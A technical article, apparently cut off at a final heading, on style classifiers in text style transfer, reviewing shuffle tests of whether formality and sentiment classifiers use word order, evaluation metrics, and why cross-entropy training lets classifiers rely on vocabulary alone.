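# Style classifiers that ignore sentence structure, and their effect on generated text

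## How style classifiers judge and train text generators

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a text to change a chosen attribute, such as its formality, while keeping the rest of its content the same. *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (Rao and Tetreault, 2018) gives a typical example, in which a person rewrote the informal sentence "Gotta see both sides of the story." as "You have to consider both sides of the story." The main part of an automatic system is a generator, usually a neural network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input sentence into a vector of numbers, and the decoder produces a new sentence from that vector, word by word.

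Researchers usually pair the generator with a style classifier, a model that returns the probability that a text has a given attribute. Suppose the generator has produced the formal sentence above and the classifier returns 0.9 for "formal". In evaluation, researchers count the sentence as a success because its score exceeds 0.5, and they report the share of successes over a whole test set. In training, they convert the score into an error signal and adjust the generator's weights so that its later outputs score higher. A score of 0.2 would lead to a much larger correction.

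### Labels without pairs

Developers train machine translation systems on sentences paired with their translations, but equivalent pairs are rarely available for style transfer. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, note that writers hardly ever produce two texts with the same content in different styles, and that building such pairs on purpose is expensive. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer in Text*, faced this problem when they tried to turn the titles of scientific papers into news headlines. They could collect more than 100,000 of each, but few news reports on research have a matching paper.

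The usual dataset has a style label on every sentence but no rewrites, so there is no correct output for the generator to imitate in training or be compared with at test time. A classifier can train and evaluate the generator instead because it needs only the labels. In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) add that developers can train one classifier per attribute, each on its own dataset, and then combine them. They controlled sentiment and verb tense together, although they knew of no corpus with labels for both.

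Two datasets recur throughout this research. Rao and Tetreault built one of them, GYAFC (Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus). They took sentences of 5 to 25 words from a question-and-answer forum, discarded questions and anything with a web link, and kept the two topic areas with the most informal writing (entertainment and music, family and relationships). Crowdworkers then wrote one formal version of each informal sentence, for roughly 53,000 sentences per area. More experienced workers wrote four versions of each test sentence.

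GYAFC is therefore an exception among style datasets because it has pairs, but many systems ignore them in training. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) and *Syntax Matters! Syntax-Controlled in Text Style Transfer* (Hu, Lee and Aggarwal, 2021) both treat the formal and informal sentences as two unpaired collections and use the human rewrites only for evaluation, so GYAFC serves to test methods meant for styles without pairs.

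Yelp is a collection of restaurant reviews labeled by star rating. In *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) counted reviews above three stars as positive and reviews below three as negative, then gave every sentence the label of its review, so "We sat by the window" is labeled positive if the customer left five stars. They call this an oversimplification. To reduce its effect, they dropped reviews of more than ten sentences, where neutral sentences are more common, and sentences of more than fifteen words, which left 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences. Human rewrites are scarce. The version of Yelp in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* came with one per test sentence, and crowdworkers had to write three more.

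### The classifiers themselves

Hu, Lee and Aggarwal list TextCNNs, recurrent networks and transformers as the popular classifiers in style transfer. More recent work mostly fine-tunes a pretrained encoder.

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) introduced the convolutional network known as TextCNN. It represents each word as a vector and slides filters along the sentence. Each filter computes one number for every window of a few consecutive words. Kim used windows of three, four and five words, with 100 filters for each length, and kept only the highest number from each filter. A final layer computes the label probabilities from the resulting 300 numbers, regardless of the sentence's length. The order of words inside a window affects the result, but the window's position in the sentence hardly does.

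A recurrent network reads the sentence one word at a time and updates a vector, called its state, after each word. In a common variant, the gated recurrent unit, one gate controls how much of the old state goes into a proposed new state, and another controls how the old and proposed states are mixed to form the next state. The classifier computes its label from the states, typically the last one. Fu and colleagues used a similar network, the LSTM, as their style classifier.

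The transformer recomputes each word's vector as a weighted average over all the words in the sentence, rather than keeping a running state. The weights depend on the words themselves, and the process repeats over several layers. Position codes added to the word vectors supply information about word order. A transformer trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so the style dataset is its only source of information about English. Hu, Lee and Aggarwal's version of one such dataset, GYAFC, has about 102,000 labelled sentences.

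A pretrained encoder has the same architecture, but its developers first train it to fill in hidden words in a very large body of text. A researcher then adds a small output layer and continues training on the style labels. BERT is the best-known model of this kind. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found in *RoBERTa* that BERT had received too little training, and they released an improved version. According to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024), the new version was trained on 160GB of text, more than ten times BERT's amount, with hidden words chosen anew on each pass over a sentence.

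These encoders now do much of the scoring. *LMStyle Benchmark* (2024) calls classifier-based scoring the dominant way to measure style strength and cites RoBERTa as one of the models used. *RT-SFT* (2026) builds its training pairs by translating text into another language and back. It trains a BERT classifier for each target style and applies it to rewrites by large language models.

### The training objective

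In its basic form, the objective that the generator minimises has two terms:

L = L_rec + λL_cla

Hu, Lee and Aggarwal use exactly this form. L_rec is the reconstruction loss. The encoder turns a sentence *s* into a vector *z*, and the decoder has to reproduce *s* from *z* together with a code for the sentence's original style, y_o:

L_rec = −log P(s | z, y_o)

The loss is small when the decoder gives the original sentence a high probability, so this term rewards keeping the content.

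L_cla is the classification loss. The decoder receives the same vector *z* but the code for the target style, y_t, and produces a rewrite, s̃. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target style, averaged over the training sentences:

L_cla = −log P(y_t | s̃)

With natural logarithms, the loss term is 1.61 for a rewrite that the classifier rates 0.2 formal and 0.11 for one it rates 0.9. Any change that raises the classifier's probability lowers this term. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Hu, Lee and Aggarwal set it to 1. They train the classifier first and then freeze it, so only the generator changes.

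Training the generator requires calculating how a small change in its weights would change the loss, but a choice between whole words does not vary smoothly. Hu, Yang and colleagues get around this by giving the classifier a "soft" sentence. If the decoder gives "consider" a probability of 0.7 and "see" 0.3, the classifier receives a blend of the two word vectors in those proportions. The loss then varies smoothly with the proportions, so the correction can pass back through the classifier into the generator. As training goes on, the method sharpens the blend until it is close to a single word.

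Reinforcement learning avoids the blend because the generator produces real words. The classifier's output becomes a reward, and training makes highly rewarded text more probable. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses this kind of reward for styles that come in degrees. When the scoring model returns an intensity, the reward is highest at the requested intensity and falls off on either side along a bell curve. The method also directly rewards vocabulary typical of the target style.

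Some systems train the classifier and the generator against each other. In Shen and colleagues' model, convolutional networks learn to tell real sentences of a style from transferred ones, while the generator learns to produce sentences that are harder to tell apart from real ones. Fu and colleagues attach a classifier to the encoder's vector and train the encoder until the classifier can no longer recover the original style from that vector.

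In the basic objective, L_rec applies only when the decoder is rebuilding a real sentence in its original style, not to the rewrite. Rebuilding real sentences teaches the decoder a good deal about well-formed English, and some of that carries over to the rewrite. But the only direct feedback on the rewrite is the classifier's probability, and no term in L measures its grammar separately.

### The three usual measures

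Troiano and colleagues say a successful rewrite has to show the new style, preserve the content and read as if a person had written it. Each requirement has a standard automatic measure.

Style accuracy, which Fu and colleagues call transfer strength, is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style (N_right / N_total). The classifier may be an off-the-shelf one. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), for example, uses a formality classifier fine-tuned on GYAFC and labels each output formal or informal using a threshold of 0.5. The classifier may also be the one that guided the generator's training, as in the work of Hu, Lee and Aggarwal. Using the same classifier for training and evaluation is one reason to doubt that the score measures style alone.

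The standard measure of content preservation is BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation. It calculates what proportion of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in a reference text. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Some datasets, such as GYAFC, include human rewrites that serve as references. When there are none, researchers compare the output with its source sentence, a measure called self-BLEU. The introductory overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes that overlap as a proxy for preserved content.

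The opening example shows how rough a proxy self-BLEU is. Counting the full stop as a word, the formal rewrite has ten words and shares the six-word run "both sides of the story." with its source. The proportions of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the source are 6/10, 5/9, 4/8 and 3/7, which give a self-BLEU of about 52 out of 100. A system that copied the input unchanged would score 100. Ordinary BLEU also rewards copying. Rao and Tetreault scored their informal test sentences, unchanged, against the four formal versions and got 50.7.

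Other measures of content compare vectors. Fu and colleagues describe a sentence by the minimum, mean and maximum of its word vectors along each dimension, and take the cosine similarity between source and output. None of these values depends on word order, so a scrambled output gets the same score as an intact one. Word overlap, a simpler count of shared words that Hu, Lee and Aggarwal also report, ignores word order too.

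Fluency usually means perplexity. A language model goes through the output and gives each word a probability in light of the words before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

If a language model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which researchers treat as more fluent. Hu, Lee and Aggarwal fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on their two datasets to measure perplexity, and the human rewrites in GYAFC scored between 24 and 27. *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) cites an earlier argument that perplexity does not necessarily match what people find fluent.

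Researchers report all three measures because each is easy to satisfy alone. Fu and colleagues observe that a model could reach 100% transfer strength by producing only words typical of the target style.

### Style in the words and style in their arrangement

Syntax is how the words in a sentence are arranged and depend on one another, and it includes word order. *A Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Perspective for Understanding Style in Text* (Verma and Srinivasan, 2019) distinguishes between differences of style in vocabulary and in syntax. "Chocolates, although tasty, can kill you" and "Chocolates, although palatable, can kill you" differ in one word, and the second is more literary. For syntax, the paper contrasts the active "I shall always remember my first visit to Boston" with the passive "My first visit to Boston will always be remembered". Those sentences also differ in a few small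 words, but "Whom did you speak to?" and "To whom did you speak?" contain exactly the same words, and the second is more formal.

Sentiment often depends on a single word, while formality tends to depend on the whole sentence. A competing system made one of Shen and colleagues' test inputs, "consistently slow.", positive by changing "slow" to "good". In another GYAFC pair, "I'd say it is punk though." becomes "However, I do believe it to be punk." The formal version moves the contrast word from the end to the front and replaces the clause "it is punk" with the infinitive construction "it to be punk". Informal writers also leave out subjects ("Haven't seen the tv series"), which a formal version has to restore. For reasons like these, Hu, Lee and Aggarwal expect syntax to matter more for formality than for other styles.

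The GYAFC data only partly support that. Rao and Tetreault checked by hand what workers had changed in a sample of the rewrites. Workers paraphrased in 47% of them and completed unfinished sentences in 15%, and both can alter sentence structure. But they also changed capitalization in 46%, punctuation in 40%, spelling in 14% and contractions in 12%. A classifier can pick up many of those cues without information about sentence structure.

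Sentiment depends partly on word order because of negation. In Verma and Srinivasan's example, "not too terrible", the strongest word suggests the wrong sentiment. "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" use the same words to express opposite opinions, so a classifier that only registered which words occur would score them identically. The networks described above receive the words in order, but Hu, Lee and Aggarwal found that shuffling the words of GYAFC sentences lowered such classifiers' accuracy by only a few points.

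## Testing whether a classifier uses word order

The shuffle test scores the same sentences twice, first as people wrote them and then with their words in random order. It has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary sentences.
2. Measure its accuracy on ordinary test sentences.
3. Put the words of every test sentence in random order, but keep the sentence's original label.
4. Measure the accuracy again on the shuffled sentences.

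Shuffling the sentence "You have to consider both sides of the story", labeled "formal", might produce "story both have of You sides the to consider". A classifier that used only which words occur would give both versions the same probability of being formal, so shuffling would not change its accuracy. If a classifier needed word order for every decision, it could only guess, and its accuracy would drop to about 50% on a shuffled test set with two equally common labels.

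Researchers can do step 3 in different ways. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) split each sentence at the spaces, left the final punctuation mark in place, and shuffled again whenever the result matched the original. They repeated the test with ten random orders and averaged the results, since a single shuffle can give an unrepresentative result.

### Formality classifiers on GYAFC

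Hu, Lee and Aggarwal ran the test on three classifiers that they had trained on GYAFC. These are the accuracies in percent, before and after shuffling:

| Classifier | All sentences | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 88.6 → 85.3 (−3.3) | 91.3 → 84.9 (−6.4) | 86.4 → 85.5 (−0.9) |
| Recurrent network | 85.6 → 82.2 (−3.4) | 84.6 → 74.8 (−9.8) | 86.4 → 87.8 (+1.4) |
| Transformer | 84.9 → 82.9 (−2.0) | 86.7 → 80.5 (−6.2) | 83.7 → 84.6 (+0.9) |

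Almost all of the loss in overall accuracy comes from formal sentences, while accuracy on informal sentences hardly changes and even rises for two of the classifiers. The test set has about 1,000 formal and 1,300 informal sentences, so the recurrent network classified about 98 fewer formal sentences correctly, while the changes for informal sentences were between 12 and 18 sentences. Hu, Lee and Aggarwal give one figure per condition, with no spread over repeated shuffles, so the informal changes could be chance, but the formal changes are too large and too consistent to be.

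Hu, Lee and Aggarwal suggest that the classifiers concentrated on words typical of each style and neglected syntax. They base this mainly on the informal sentences. Informal English has its own syntax, which differs from random order, so the output of a classifier that had learned it should have changed when the words were shuffled. They conclude that existing style classifiers "cannot learn sentence syntax effectively".

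That conclusion is stronger than the table supports. A classifier with no access to word order would have kept every label after shuffling, but all three lost at least six points on formal sentences. These are net losses, so if shuffling also corrected some wrong labels on formal sentences, more labels changed than the table suggests. Word order therefore affected the classifiers' output, but most sentences kept their label when shuffled.

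### Pretrained classifiers on sentiment and grammar

Pham and colleagues tested classifiers built on the pretrained encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a lighter variant of BERT). They used tasks from GLUE, a common benchmark for language understanding. These included SST-2, where the classifier labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and CoLA, where it decides whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

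Unlike the test on GYAFC, theirs used only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly in normal order, and they dropped some of these at random until both labels were equally common. Accuracy before shuffling is therefore 100%, and accuracy after shuffling is the share of sentences that the classifier still labelled correctly. On SST-2, this share averaged 84.04% across the three encoders. A RoBERTa classifier labelled both "the film's performances are thrilling" and "'s thrilling film are performances the" positive, each with a confidence that rounds to 1.00.

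To compare tasks, Pham and colleagues define a word-order sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

Here p is the accuracy on shuffled sentences and b is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50 for two balanced labels. A score of 0 means that no verdict changed, and a score of 1 means that accuracy fell all the way to the guessing level. For SST-2:

s = (100 − 84.04) / (100 − 50) = 0.32

For CoLA, accuracy after shuffling was 50.69%:

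s = (100 − 50.69) / (100 − 50) = 0.99

The CoLA classifiers labelled nearly all the shuffled sentences unacceptable, which was reasonable because shuffling usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. Half of the sentences had been unacceptable before shuffling, so about half of the labels counted as correct and the rest as errors. That accuracy did not come from guessing, and average confidence rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95. The sentiment classifiers that were insensitive to word order used the same three encoders, so the architecture cannot explain their insensitivity. The other four two-label tasks, which compare pairs of texts, scored between 0.21 and 0.49.

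The 84.04% is not directly comparable with the GYAFC accuracies, because it covers only sentences that the classifier first got right, while they cover all test sentences. In normal order, the three SST-2 classifiers averaged 92.7% accuracy. If 84.04% of those correct verdicts stay correct after shuffling, accuracy falls to roughly 77.9%, plus any gain from errors that shuffling corrects. Even if shuffling corrected every error, accuracy would reach only 85.2%. The fall is therefore at least seven points, compared with two to three and a half on GYAFC. This is surprising if formality depends more on syntax than sentiment does, although the two experiments also differ in their models and data.

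Pham and colleagues also tried a milder change, swapping only two random nouns in each sentence. "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" becomes "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", which is still grammatical but means something else. On SST-2, 97.78% of correct predictions did not change, giving a sensitivity of 0.04. They take this as further evidence that the classifiers ignore word order, because changing the meaning hardly affected the predictions.

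This evidence is weak for sentiment, because adjectives and verbs express most opinions and the swap does not move them. Exchanging "film" and "performances" in the sentence above gives a clumsy sentence that is still positive, so the classifier's label should not change. A better test would swap the words that express the opinion, such as "good" and "bad" in the earlier example "The food was good, not bad".

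### Shuffling the training set instead

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, shuffled the words of every training text, trained an LSTM on the result and tested it on texts in normal order. Unlike the usual shuffle test, which measures whether a trained classifier uses word order, this test measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when it can't learn from word order during training.

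On Yelp reviews, accuracy was 95.11% with the original training set and 93.49% with the shuffled one, so shuffling raised the error rate by a third, from 4.89% to 6.51%. When the classifier had to identify the topic of a question-and-answer text, shuffling barely changed accuracy (72.78% with the original set and 72.89% with the shuffled one). Shen and colleagues conclude that word order matters for sentiment but hardly at all for topic.

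One of the reviews that only the LSTM with shuffled training data got wrong shows how word order helps. The review is negative but contains "friendly", "nice", "great" and "likes". The complaint is in phrases such as "just okay, not great", which a classifier can recognise only if it knows which words stood together.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that word order may matter mostly because it determines which words are neighbours. Shen and colleagues built several classifiers that cannot use word order because they only average a text's word vectors or take their maximum. The best of these reached 93.76% on Yelp, about the same as the LSTM with shuffled training data. Another classifier averages the vectors inside each short window of neighbouring words, then takes the maximum over all the windows. It reached 95.81%, slightly better than the LSTM with normal training data. Averaging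 discards the order of the words inside a window, so this classifier gained two points mainly from information about which words were neighbours. The LSTM's drop in accuracy with shuffled training data may therefore have had little to do with syntax beyond which words were neighbours.

These figures do not apply directly to style transfer. The reviews average 138 words, and a long review usually has many opinion words with the same sentiment, while the Yelp sentences used in style transfer have at most fifteen words. Shen and colleagues found that order matters more in short texts. On SST-2, the best of their order-blind classifiers reached 84.3%, compared with 88.1% for Kim's convolutional network. The LSTM was also trained only on scrambled text and tested only on normal text, so some of the loss could come from that mismatch. Training and testing a second LSTM entirely on shuffled text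 would separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of losing word order.

### Newer classifiers

The results above describe models from 2018 to 2021, and there appears to be no published shuffle test of a formality or sentiment classifier from 2025 or 2026. This gap matters most for formality, because Hu, Lee and Aggarwal did not test the pretrained encoders that are now used for much of the scoring. Pham and colleagues' results make it likely that a formality classifier built on such an encoder would also keep most of its predictions after shuffling, but they tested only sentiment.

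In the nearest recent experiment, Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) trained classifiers to predict a different label, namely which language model had written a text. The best classifier chose correctly among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they shuffled the words of the responses, they found what they call a minimal decline in accuracy. They infer that a substantial part of each model's recognisable style comes from how often it uses particular words.

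They also ran the opposite experiment, in which another language model rephrased or translated the responses, changing the words but keeping the meaning. Accuracy still exceeded 90%, so the classifiers don't rely on vocabulary alone. Together with the shuffle result, this shows that the texts contain several kinds of evidence about their source, and that a classifier can often do without one of them.

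### What a stable verdict can mean

A shuffle test can also miss a formality classifier's use of word order. Suppose that a classifier adds up the evidence for "formal" and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In one sentence, vocabulary contributes 4 and word order contributes 1, giving a probability of 0.993. If shuffling removes the contribution of word order, the probability falls to 0.982 and the verdict stays the same. In another sentence, vocabulary contributes −0.5 and word order again contributes 1. Shuffling then lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38, which changes the verdict. Word order contributes equally to both totals, but a test that counts only changed verdicts detects it only in the second sentence.

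High accuracy after shuffling therefore means that the words alone are usually enough to determine the label, though the classifier may still have learned something about their order. Changes in probability would reveal more than changes in accuracy, and the generator's training loss also depends on the probability. In the first example, scrambling the sentence raises the classification loss by only about 0.01, so the generator would receive a very small penalty for a very bad sentence even though the classifier does use word order.

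Pham and colleagues tried to make classifiers more sensitive to word order. They first trained RoBERTa to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on each task as usual. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, sensitivity rose from 0.31 to 0.46, but accuracy on normal sentences did not improve. It averaged 94.22% over five runs, compared with 94.50% for ordinary RoBERTa. The extra sensitivity probably didn't help because a single strongly positive or negative word so often determines the label. On the other four tasks they tried, average accuracy rose slightly.

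The label in step 3 is also a problem. Nobody can say whether "story both have of You sides the to consider" is formal, because its words come from a formal sentence but no formal writer would produce it. The test counts "formal" as correct and "informal" as an error, so accuracy on shuffled sentences measures agreement with the original sentence's label. CoLA does not have this problem because "unacceptable" is the right label for nearly any shuffled sentence, whereas SST-2 and GYAFC have no such label.

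Pham and colleagues argue that a system which truly understood language would perform at chance on shuffled input if it could not reject that input. That standard seems too strict for sentiment. Most readers would correctly guess that "'s thrilling film are performances the" came from a positive review. Pham and colleagues themselves cite research in which people responded as strongly to scrambled sentences as to normal ones, as long as words that belong together stayed close.

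The missing label probably explains the difference between the two classes on GYAFC. Informal sentences in the dataset often have missing subjects, unfinished clauses and stray capitals. A scrambled sentence resembles them more than it resembles careful prose, so "informal" may act as the default for anything odd. Hu, Lee and Aggarwal mention this possibility. It would explain why accuracy falls steeply on formal sentences but stays stable on informal ones, where the default matches the original label. If so, the stable accuracy is weak evidence about whether the classifiers learned informal syntax, since they could have learned it well and still had no better label for a scrambled sentence.

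A simple check for a default label would be to shuffle sentences and count how often the classifier assigns each label, without treating either as correct. The table allows a version of this. Shuffling raised the share of formal sentences that the recurrent network labelled informal from 15.4% to 25.2%, and the share of informal sentences it labelled informal from 86.4% to 87.8%. Both shares would rise if the network defaulted to "informal" on shuffled sentences. TextCNN fits this explanation less well, because the share of informal sentences it labelled informal fell slightly, from 86.4% to 85.5%.

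A random shuffle destroys more than syntax. It breaks up fixed phrases and separates "not" from the word it negates. It can also move the capital letter from the start of the sentence to the middle, and the full stop too unless the researcher keeps it in place. Since capitalization is a common cue in GYAFC, a formal sentence may be classified as informal because of a misplaced capital rather than its structure. Shuffled sentences are also unlike anything in the training data, and classifiers can behave unpredictably on such input. The drop of six to ten points on formal sentences is good evidence that the arrangement of the words affected the classifier's output, but it doesn't establish that the classifier used grammatical relations.

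### Smaller changes to the order

To find out which part of the word order matters, Pham and colleagues also shuffled blocks of two and three words, so that words inside a block kept their neighbours. With blocks of three, the question about smoking becomes "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?". On SST-2, the share of verdicts that stayed the same rose from 84.04% for single words to 88.35% for pairs and 90.56% for triples, which lowers the sensitivity from 0.32 to 0.23 and then 0.19. Keeping three-word blocks intact thus restored about 40% of the verdicts that changed when single words were shuffled. On CoLA, the share rose only from 50.69% for single words to 56.36% for triples, as expected for a task that depends on the structure of the whole sentence.

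Nobody seems to have tested a formality classifier by shuffling blocks of words while keeping the order within each block. The results would be easy to interpret for TextCNN, whose filters cover three to five words. Shuffling blocks of five words would leave some of the filters' windows intact and break those that cross a block boundary. If accuracy on formal sentences recovered as the blocks grew, the original drop in accuracy would mostly reflect broken phrases.

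Block shuffling can also show what information an encoder makes available to a classifier. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) applied it to pretrained encoders without a style classifier and compared the vectors of the original and shuffled texts by cosine similarity. For BERT, the similarity was 0.890 when blocks of eight words were shuffled and 0.724 when single words were. BERT's vectors therefore respond to word order, and they change more when the shuffled blocks are smaller. RoBERTa's pooled vectors, each of which summarises a whole text, changed less. The paper warns that the result depends on how the word vectors are combined, so a small change in the pooled vector does not prove that the encoder has lost the word order.

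Other designs choose the words to move by their grammatical role. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tests language models in five languages with three levels of disruption. The first shuffles all the words. The second shuffles only the content words, leaving function words such as "the" and "of" in place. The third exchanges a head, the word that governs a phrase, with one of the words that depend on it. In "consider both sides", the verb "consider" is the head of "sides", so the exchange gives "sides both consider". This third change disturbs a grammatical relation directly and can leave many other words in place, so it would come closer to testing a formality classifier's use of syntax than a full shuffle does.

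A test can also target a single construction. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) studies phrases like "word for word", in which a noun repeats around a preposition. A small classifier uses BERT's vectors to detect whether a sentence contains the construction. The researchers tested it by changing "word for word" to "for word word" and other wrong orders, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. A classifier that relied only on the presence of a repeated noun and a preposition would accept these too. Unlike a shuffled formal sentence, "for word word" has a definite correct label, because it is not an instance of the construction.

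### Pairs that differ only in syntax

All these methods produce broken sentences. Minimal pairs avoid this because both sentences are well formed and differ in only one respect. The earlier pair, "Whom did you speak to?" and "To whom did you speak?", is ideal for testing formality classifiers. Both sentences contain the same words, so a classifier without access to word order could not pick the more formal one more often than chance.

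Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *StylePTB*, built a large collection of such material. They took sentences of 5 to 12 words from the Penn Treebank, a corpus that comes with a grammatical analysis of every sentence, and used rules to make one specific change at a time. The collection has 59,767 pairs for 21 types of change. Two types are especially useful here:

- 467 pairs move a prepositional phrase between the front and the back of the sentence, as in "In Indianapolis Lilly declined comment" and "Lilly declined comment in Indianapolis".
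- 2,808 pairs switch between active and passive, as in "Bureaucrats not politicians draft most bills" and "Most bills are drafted by bureaucrats not politicians".

Only moving a phrase keeps the vocabulary constant. The passive adds "are" and "by", which a classifier could learn to detect. Lyu and colleagues also count changes of tense as syntax, but replacing "is" with "was" changes a word's form, which a classifier could detect without using word order.

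StylePTB introduced the pairs to test text generators, but a researcher could also use them to test a classifier in two ways. Training a new classifier to tell whether a phrase is at the front or back of a sentence would show whether the architecture can learn the difference. Giving the pairs to an existing formality classifier would show whether the probability it assigns to "formal" changes with the phrase's position, which is closer to the question of whether the classifier uses word order. The second test requires human judgments of which sentence in each pair is more formal, because StylePTB labels only the grammatical change.

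Those judgments may be hard to get, because when two sentences differ only in order, the difference in style can be so slight that people disagree about it. Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, discuss a pair of sentences in which the phrase "towards the end of 1997" comes either first or last. Their source data label the version with the phrase last as simpler, but Wegmann and Nguyen point out that the other version could equally count as simpler because it structures the sentence more clearly. A test set would have to keep only the pairs on which people agree.

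Wegmann and Nguyen do this filtering in their benchmark, STEL, which controls for content. Each task starts with two anchor sentences that have the same meaning but different styles, such as "r u a fan of them or something?" and "Are you one of their fans?". The model then receives a second pair about something else and has to match each sentence to the anchor in the same style. Five people judged each formality task, and Wegmann and Nguyen kept the tasks that at least three people solved correctly. The benchmark includes 815 formality tasks, all from GYAFC.

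BERT solved 82% of the test items and RoBERTa 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither model was trained on style, so these figures describe the encoders, not finished style classifiers. They are also weak evidence about syntax, because the sentences in a pair usually differ in vocabulary, spelling and punctuation at once. Comparing only the frequency of punctuation marks solved 58%.

*StyleDistance* (2024) describes a harder version of the task, STEL-or-Content, in which the model has to choose between a sentence that shares the anchor's style and one that shares its content. Only models trained specifically to ignore content preferred the sentence with the same style. This matters for classifiers because style often correlates with topic. If the formal sentences in a dataset are mostly about work and the informal ones mostly about films, a classifier can get the label right from the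 topic.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how far a classifier will exploit such a link. They used English translations of the Bible, with each translation as a style, and controlled how many passages the styles had in common. Their overlap parameter is

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the style S before one knows anything about the text, and I(C; S) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows which passage C it is. At α = 0 every passage occurs in only one style, so the passage alone gives away the label. At α = 1 every passage occurs in all styles and tells the classifier nothing.

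With two translations, a RoBERTa classifier trained at α = 0 reached 94.9% accuracy on test data also at α = 0, but only 55.3% at α = 1, barely above guessing. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored 86.7% on the α = 1 data. The first classifier would have looked better in a standard evaluation, although it had learned almost nothing about style that it could use without help from content.

Training on translations of the same passages removes topic as a cue, but the translations still differ in vocabulary as well as syntax. The classifier's 86.7% accuracy could therefore come largely from individual words, such as an archaic pronoun that only one translation uses. Shuffling the words within each test passage would show how much of that accuracy remains without word order.

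## Why training lets a classifier rely on words alone

Researchers train nearly all style classifiers to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log P(correct label) over the training sentences. This loss depends only on the probabilities the classifier returns, so a classifier that counts words has the same loss as one that analyses sentence structure if both return the same probabilities.

The weight updates are just as neutral. A logistic classifier, the simplest kind, describes text *i* by a list of feature values xᵢ, multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function σ. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives the gradient of its cross-entropy loss:

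∇L(w) = (1/n) Σ (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for one label and 0 for the other, and training moves the weights against the gradient. How far a weight moves depends on the classifier's error on each sentence and on its feature's value in that sentence. The formula is the same whether the feature records the word "gotta" or the position of a preposition.

### Adding up words

A bag-of-words classifier has one feature for each word in its vocabulary, namely how often the word occurs in the text. Suppose that training on restaurant reviews produced these invented weights, where positive numbers count towards "positive":

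| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| the, food, was | 0 |
| good | +2.0 |
| not | −0.8 |
| terrible | −3.0 |

"Not" has a negative weight because customers use it more often in complaints ("not good", "not worth it"). "The food was terrible" gets a total of −3.0, which the logistic function converts into a 5% probability of being positive. "The food was not terrible" gets −3.8, or 2%, so the classifier rates faint praise as more negative than a plain complaint. All 120 orderings of those five words get −3.8, because addition gives the same total in any order.

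Other weights would not solve the problem. Let b be a constant that the classifier adds to every total, and let g, t and n be the weights of "good", "terrible" and "not". The classifier should give "good" and "not terrible" positive totals, so b + g > 0 and b + t + n > 0. Adding these inequalities gives 2b + g + t + n > 0. It should give "terrible" and "not good" negative totals, so b + t < 0 and b + g + n < 0. Adding these gives 2b + g + t + n < 0, which contradicts the first result, so every bag-of-words classifier gets at least one of the four phrases wrong.

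A classifier that ignores word order can still reach a low loss, because the labels of most sentences in a sentiment dataset do not depend on negation. The order-blind classifiers in *Baseline Needs More Love* (Shen et al.), for example, labelled more than 80% of SST-2 sentences correctly.

### Windows of three words

A convolutional network can learn "not terrible", since both words fit into one window and a filter can return a high number when they occur in that order. Beyond the window, max-pooling discards almost everything. Take filters of width three and the broken sentence "the food is good the food", which contains four windows:

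- the food is
- food is good
- is good the
- good the food

The longer text, "the food is good the food is good the food", has eight windows, which are the same four occurring twice each. Suppose a filter returns 0.2, 2.1, 0.4 and 0.1 for those four. Max-pooling keeps only the 2.1, whether it occurs once or twice. Every other filter also has the same maximum for both texts, whatever its weights, so the final layer receives identical numbers and returns identical probabilities. Many implementations add blank positions at the edges, but the probabilities still match because both texts begin and end with "the food".

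Kim's TextCNN also has windows of four and five words, so it could score these two texts differently, because the window "good the food is" occurs only in the longer one. But two full copies of "the food is good" already contain every window of three, four or five words found in any larger number of copies. A hundred copies would therefore get the same score as two, however the model was trained.

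### Having word order and using it

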